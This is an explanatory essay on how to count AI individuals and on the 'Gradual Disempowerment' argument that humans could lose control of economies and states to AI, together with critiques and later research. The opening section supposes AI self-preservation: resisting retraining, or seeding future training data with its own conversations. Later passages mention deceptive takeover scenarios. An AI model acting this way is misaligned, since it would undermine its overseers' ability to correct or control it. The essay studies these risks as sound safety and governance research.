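Any account of many agents needs a way to count them, and the essay *The Pando Problem* examines why this is hard for AI. It is named after Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah with about 47,000 trunks that are all parts of a single clone. Whether Pando is one organism or thousands depends on why one is asking. When researchers warn that an AI might scheme or try to preserve its goals, they assume that a definite individual is doing so. This assumption is harmless for humans, because one body goes with one mind and one set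 of memories. For an AI, the individual could be the trained weights, a character that those weights produce, or a single conversation.

The answer affects what an AI that wanted to preserve itself would do. If it identified with its weights, it might resist retraining. If it identified with its character, it might not care about its weights but might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. Copies that saw themselves as one agent might sacrifice some of their number for the group. Lawyers face a related problem when an AI agent causes harm. According to *How to Count AIs*, a court must first determine which AI caused it.

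In 2026 Kulveit and his collaborators developed these ideas in a longer paper with experiments on AI identity, which was the group's main work on the subject that year. They found that telling a model to identify with its weights, its character or some other coherent unit could change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. They also described how an AI's situation differs from a person's even when both want the same thing. A person who suspects a trick can refuse and will remember it next time. If an AI refuses, the user can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, knowing what made the AI suspicious, while the AI has no memory of the first attempt.

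The experiments also showed that a model's description of its own nature shifted with the assumptions of the person talking to it, even when the conversation had nothing to do with AI. This makes the subject difficult to study by asking the models.

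## Gradual disempowerment: the argument and the objections

Companies and states are agents made up of people, and AI could take over much of what those people do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its institutions in this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Two of the six authors, Kulveit and Nora Ammann, belonged to ACS, which Ammann listed as her second affiliation. The others were Raymond Douglas, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud.

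The paper appeared online in January 2025 and in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Position papers argue for a view and need not report experiments, and this one relies on reasoning and historical comparison.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. A company that treats its workers badly enough will lose them, and a government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. A culture has to keep its members alive and working, or it dies out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because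 nobody has ever lived without it.

AI could supply the labour, decisions and ideas that institutions now get from people. Competition then rewards the institutions that switch. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. AI may be chosen over people even where it is no better, if other AI systems are choosing. In an ACS experiment, language models favoured product descriptions written by AI.

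Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to plot a takeover, because each firm, ministry and voter can make a choice that looks sensible at the time. This distinguishes it from the more familiar story in which an AI system with its own goals deceives its makers and seizes control, and from one in which a few people use AI to stage a coup. The dangers can still combine. A co-author wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* that they were interested in the process partly because it makes a takeover more likely.

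### A state that can live without its citizens

"Gradual Disempowerment" compares future governments with rentier states, which earn most of their money from oil or another resource. Such a state needs less from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, every state could end up in a similar position.

An imaginary country has a yearly revenue of 100 billion crowns, 80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. Schools and hospitals cost 30 billion. Without them, people would earn less and pay half as much tax, so the government would lose 40 billion. Even a government that cared nothing for its citizens would keep the schools and hospitals open.

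Then AI companies take over most of the work. Revenue doubles to 200 billion, but only 20 billion of it comes from people's work. Closing the schools and hospitals would now cost the government 10 billion in taxes but save it 30 billion. The government can afford them more easily than before, but it no longer profits from them.

Citizens could still vote to keep them. But today, a government that ignores a vote faces strikes by workers, and it needs officials, police and soldiers to carry out its orders. If AI did all of their jobs, a strike would do the government little harm and nobody would be in a position to refuse an order.

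The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has kept its democracy and public services. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that a country's initial institutions matter a lot. However, every oil state still needs people to staff its offices and police force, so the comparison may understate the danger.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. (A token is the unit of text that a language model processes.) Such a tax would give a government money to share, but it would not restore the incentive, because the money would still come from AI. The tax would have to come with payout rules that a later government could not easily repeal.

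### How the losses could add up

People who lose influence over one system have less power to influence the others. Today, workers who do badly in the market can vote for protection. But if AI companies earned most of the money, they could spend it on lobbying and media. The media could persuade voters that handing more decisions to AI is progress, and the government could then drop the rules that slowed the replacement of people.

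In a long critique of the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson considered the economy, culture and the state separately. A co-author objected that this left out how losses in one system can reinforce losses in another, and that the most worrying version was one in which the belief that people should hand power to AI as fast as possible wins out. Davidson replied that the paper had not made clear to him why systems that start out good would not keep each other good, but he accepted that ordinary economic competition could spread such a belief. Competition is therefore the more important premise, because feedback between systems strengthens whatever trend is already under way.

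*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is the claim that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. It cites a 2014 source for this, which is too early to establish what such algorithms did over the next decade.

The last premise is that disempowerment would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and having no realistic way to restore it. A country that depends heavily on AI does not meet this definition if it could still vote to change course, but a country could meet it even if its people were rich. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be effectively irreversible because people would need the influence they had lost to win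 it back. That is plausible if the loss is complete, but a partial loss leaves people some means of recovery, and the paper gives no way to tell when recovery becomes impossible.

### Would honest AI advisers prevent it?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* that the scenario is implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI do what its designers intend. He expected people to ask their AI systems where a policy was leading, and to choose another if the answer was that people would lose all power. His argument holds even if the only people who ask are some of the shareholders and officials who already have power and want to keep it. He worried more about those people using AI to take power from everyone else.

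Krueger replied with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AIs compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. Krueger predicted that Team A would survive but its humans would lose control.

Greenblatt asked why both teams could not survive. The answer depends on how much the condition weakens B and what the stronger side can do with its lead. If B loses 1 percent of its strength relative to A every week, it will have about 59 percent of A's strength after a year. That could be fatal in a war, but firms of very different sizes often survive in the same market. The condition may also weaken B only slightly. Greenblatt was happy for AI to make the decisions as long as people ultimately got to spend the profits, so B's humans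 would not need to slow their AI by checking everything.

He also proposed giving each person an AI representative. Kulveit thinks this would help somewhat but not enough, because companies and states would have AI too. Someone who sues a large company today faces lawyers who are also human, but in future a person with a cheap model might face a company with a far more powerful one. The company's AI systems could also share their information and goals, while millions of personal representatives would each serve a different person. Kulveit concluded that people would still need a state that works to empower its citizens.

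Experiments could help show how AI systems of unequal ability bargain. ACS tried to study this, but Kulveit wrote in 2025 that the group had cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money, since it needs a lot of engineering and computing.

### Would owning the capital be enough?

In his critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepted that people would stop earning wages. But some people would still own the companies and machines, and if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to those owners. If AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them at more than 50 percent. He therefore expected wealth and power to become very concentrated, but in human hands. He guessed that the disempowerment of every human, with the technical problem of alignment solved, was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

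Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people without wages would rely on the state even more. A worker whose savings are stolen can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Ownership can also become a formality. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though the King has little say in how the government spends them. Duvenaud made a similar point when he told interviewer Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

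A commenter objected that the history of kings losing power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed. In all these examples, power also passed to other people, so they show that owners and rulers can lose control, but not that humanity as a whole can.

Davidson and Kulveit disagreed about culture for a related reason. Davidson expected people with money to decide what culture gets made by choosing what to watch and read. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what people want. He pointed to anonymous accounts that influence American political debate, though the people running them from India and Pakistan have almost no money. Davidson noted that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. But this ownership would not necessarily protect the audience, because owners competing for attention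 might produce whatever holds it.

The vote raises the same question of who is really in control. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to put the institution ahead of the politicians who nominally lead it. The politicians would end up approving decisions they had not made. If the systems served a president personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why politicians would not foresee losing control and change the systems' goals.

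### Could governments agree to stop?

Davidson thought they probably could, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, their leaders deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI could warn them and help them negotiate. A slow danger also gives people time to understand it and respond, so he saw less reason to work on it now than on sudden takeovers and coups.

A co-author answered that a leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. Cooperation also creates a bargaining problem, because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains.

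Political scientists discussed the same question at a workshop that several of the paper's authors organised. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied that with only two states, there is a stable outcome in which citizens keep their welfare. Patell's result shows that this outcome is possible in a model, not that real states would reach it, but it suggests that the number of competitors matters.

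Davidson also built the strongest version of the paper's scenario he could. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, using AI that does not seek power but does not fully serve people either. People adopt ideologies that excuse what they are doing. Rival states cannot verify each other's AI without inspecting its code and training data, which they will not allow. In the end, more than 99 percent of the value goes toward the AI systems' goals. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such an extreme outcome was unlikely.

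His version relies on partly misaligned AI, and much of the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit maintains that the danger remains if an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between the developer's wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He accepts that the danger disappears if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want on full reflection. Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment even if AI met only the first, lower standard.

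Another critic in the LessWrong discussion asked for a concrete story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems, not with shareholders or dictators. One of the authors replied that the first safeguard to fail would probably be the one that denies AI systems legal rights. If AI systems could own property, income would no longer have to flow to people, and Davidson's economic objection would be much weaker. This reply covers only one step of the story the critic asked for. The case that most people would lose influence, which Davidson also considers a real risk, is considerably stronger than the case that everyone would.

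### What the authors would do about it

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and politics. They also consider limits on AI, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing the income they produce. To strengthen people's influence, they suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individuals. They also want research into how to keep a whole civilisation aligned with human interests, a problem close to Kulveit's work on hierarchical agency.

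The first country or company to adopt the limits may fall behind. Davidson also thinks some of the limits could do harm. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that if AI were really aligned, refusing to hand decisions over to it could be a grave mistake.

Measuring gradual disempowerment is less controversial, but it requires a clearer definition of the term. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework for gradual disempowerment even within the narrower field of military AI. Researchers would have to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and find the thresholds beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical.

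In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz welcomed the paper but said he knew of no good solution and called all the known options horrible. He sat on the three-member SFF panel that accounted for nearly all of the 2025 recommendation for ACS, so at least one panelist knew the paper and thought well of it.

### Workshops and later research

Kulveit, Ammann, Douglas and Duvenaud organised the first workshop on the subject on 14 July 2025, alongside the machine learning conference ICML (Schaeffer 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can. The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed hierarchical agency, economics and political theory among the fields the workshop would draw on.

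Duvenaud thought nobody had proposed an especially plausible way for society to keep respecting human interests. He hoped the event would make more people realise that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. A second workshop followed in San Diego that December. One participant felt people were starting to agree on useful approaches but still lacked good answers, and another heard little specific discussion of economics or politics. The organisers scheduled a third for May 2026 in Berkeley, and *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists talks on statecraft, cultural evolution and how to pause AI development. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

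Some later research makes parts of the argument more specific. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart of one route, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI for what it calls situational disempowerment, where relying on AI distorts a person's beliefs or leads them to make choices that do not fit their values. The potential for this was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it appeared in about 8 percent.

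That figure measures a risk to individual users and is little evidence about who controls an economy or a state. The paper suggests that teams of people and AI assistants could connect the two. If such teams outcompete people working alone, but their work reflects the team members' values less well, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone entirely. The conversations do not show whether this is happening.

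*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Chip factories and power grids need workers and stable governments for now, so a society in serious trouble might not be able to keep improving its AI. An interruption would give people time to respond, but the danger would remain if existing AI was already good enough to replace them, or if development later resumed under the same competitive pressure.
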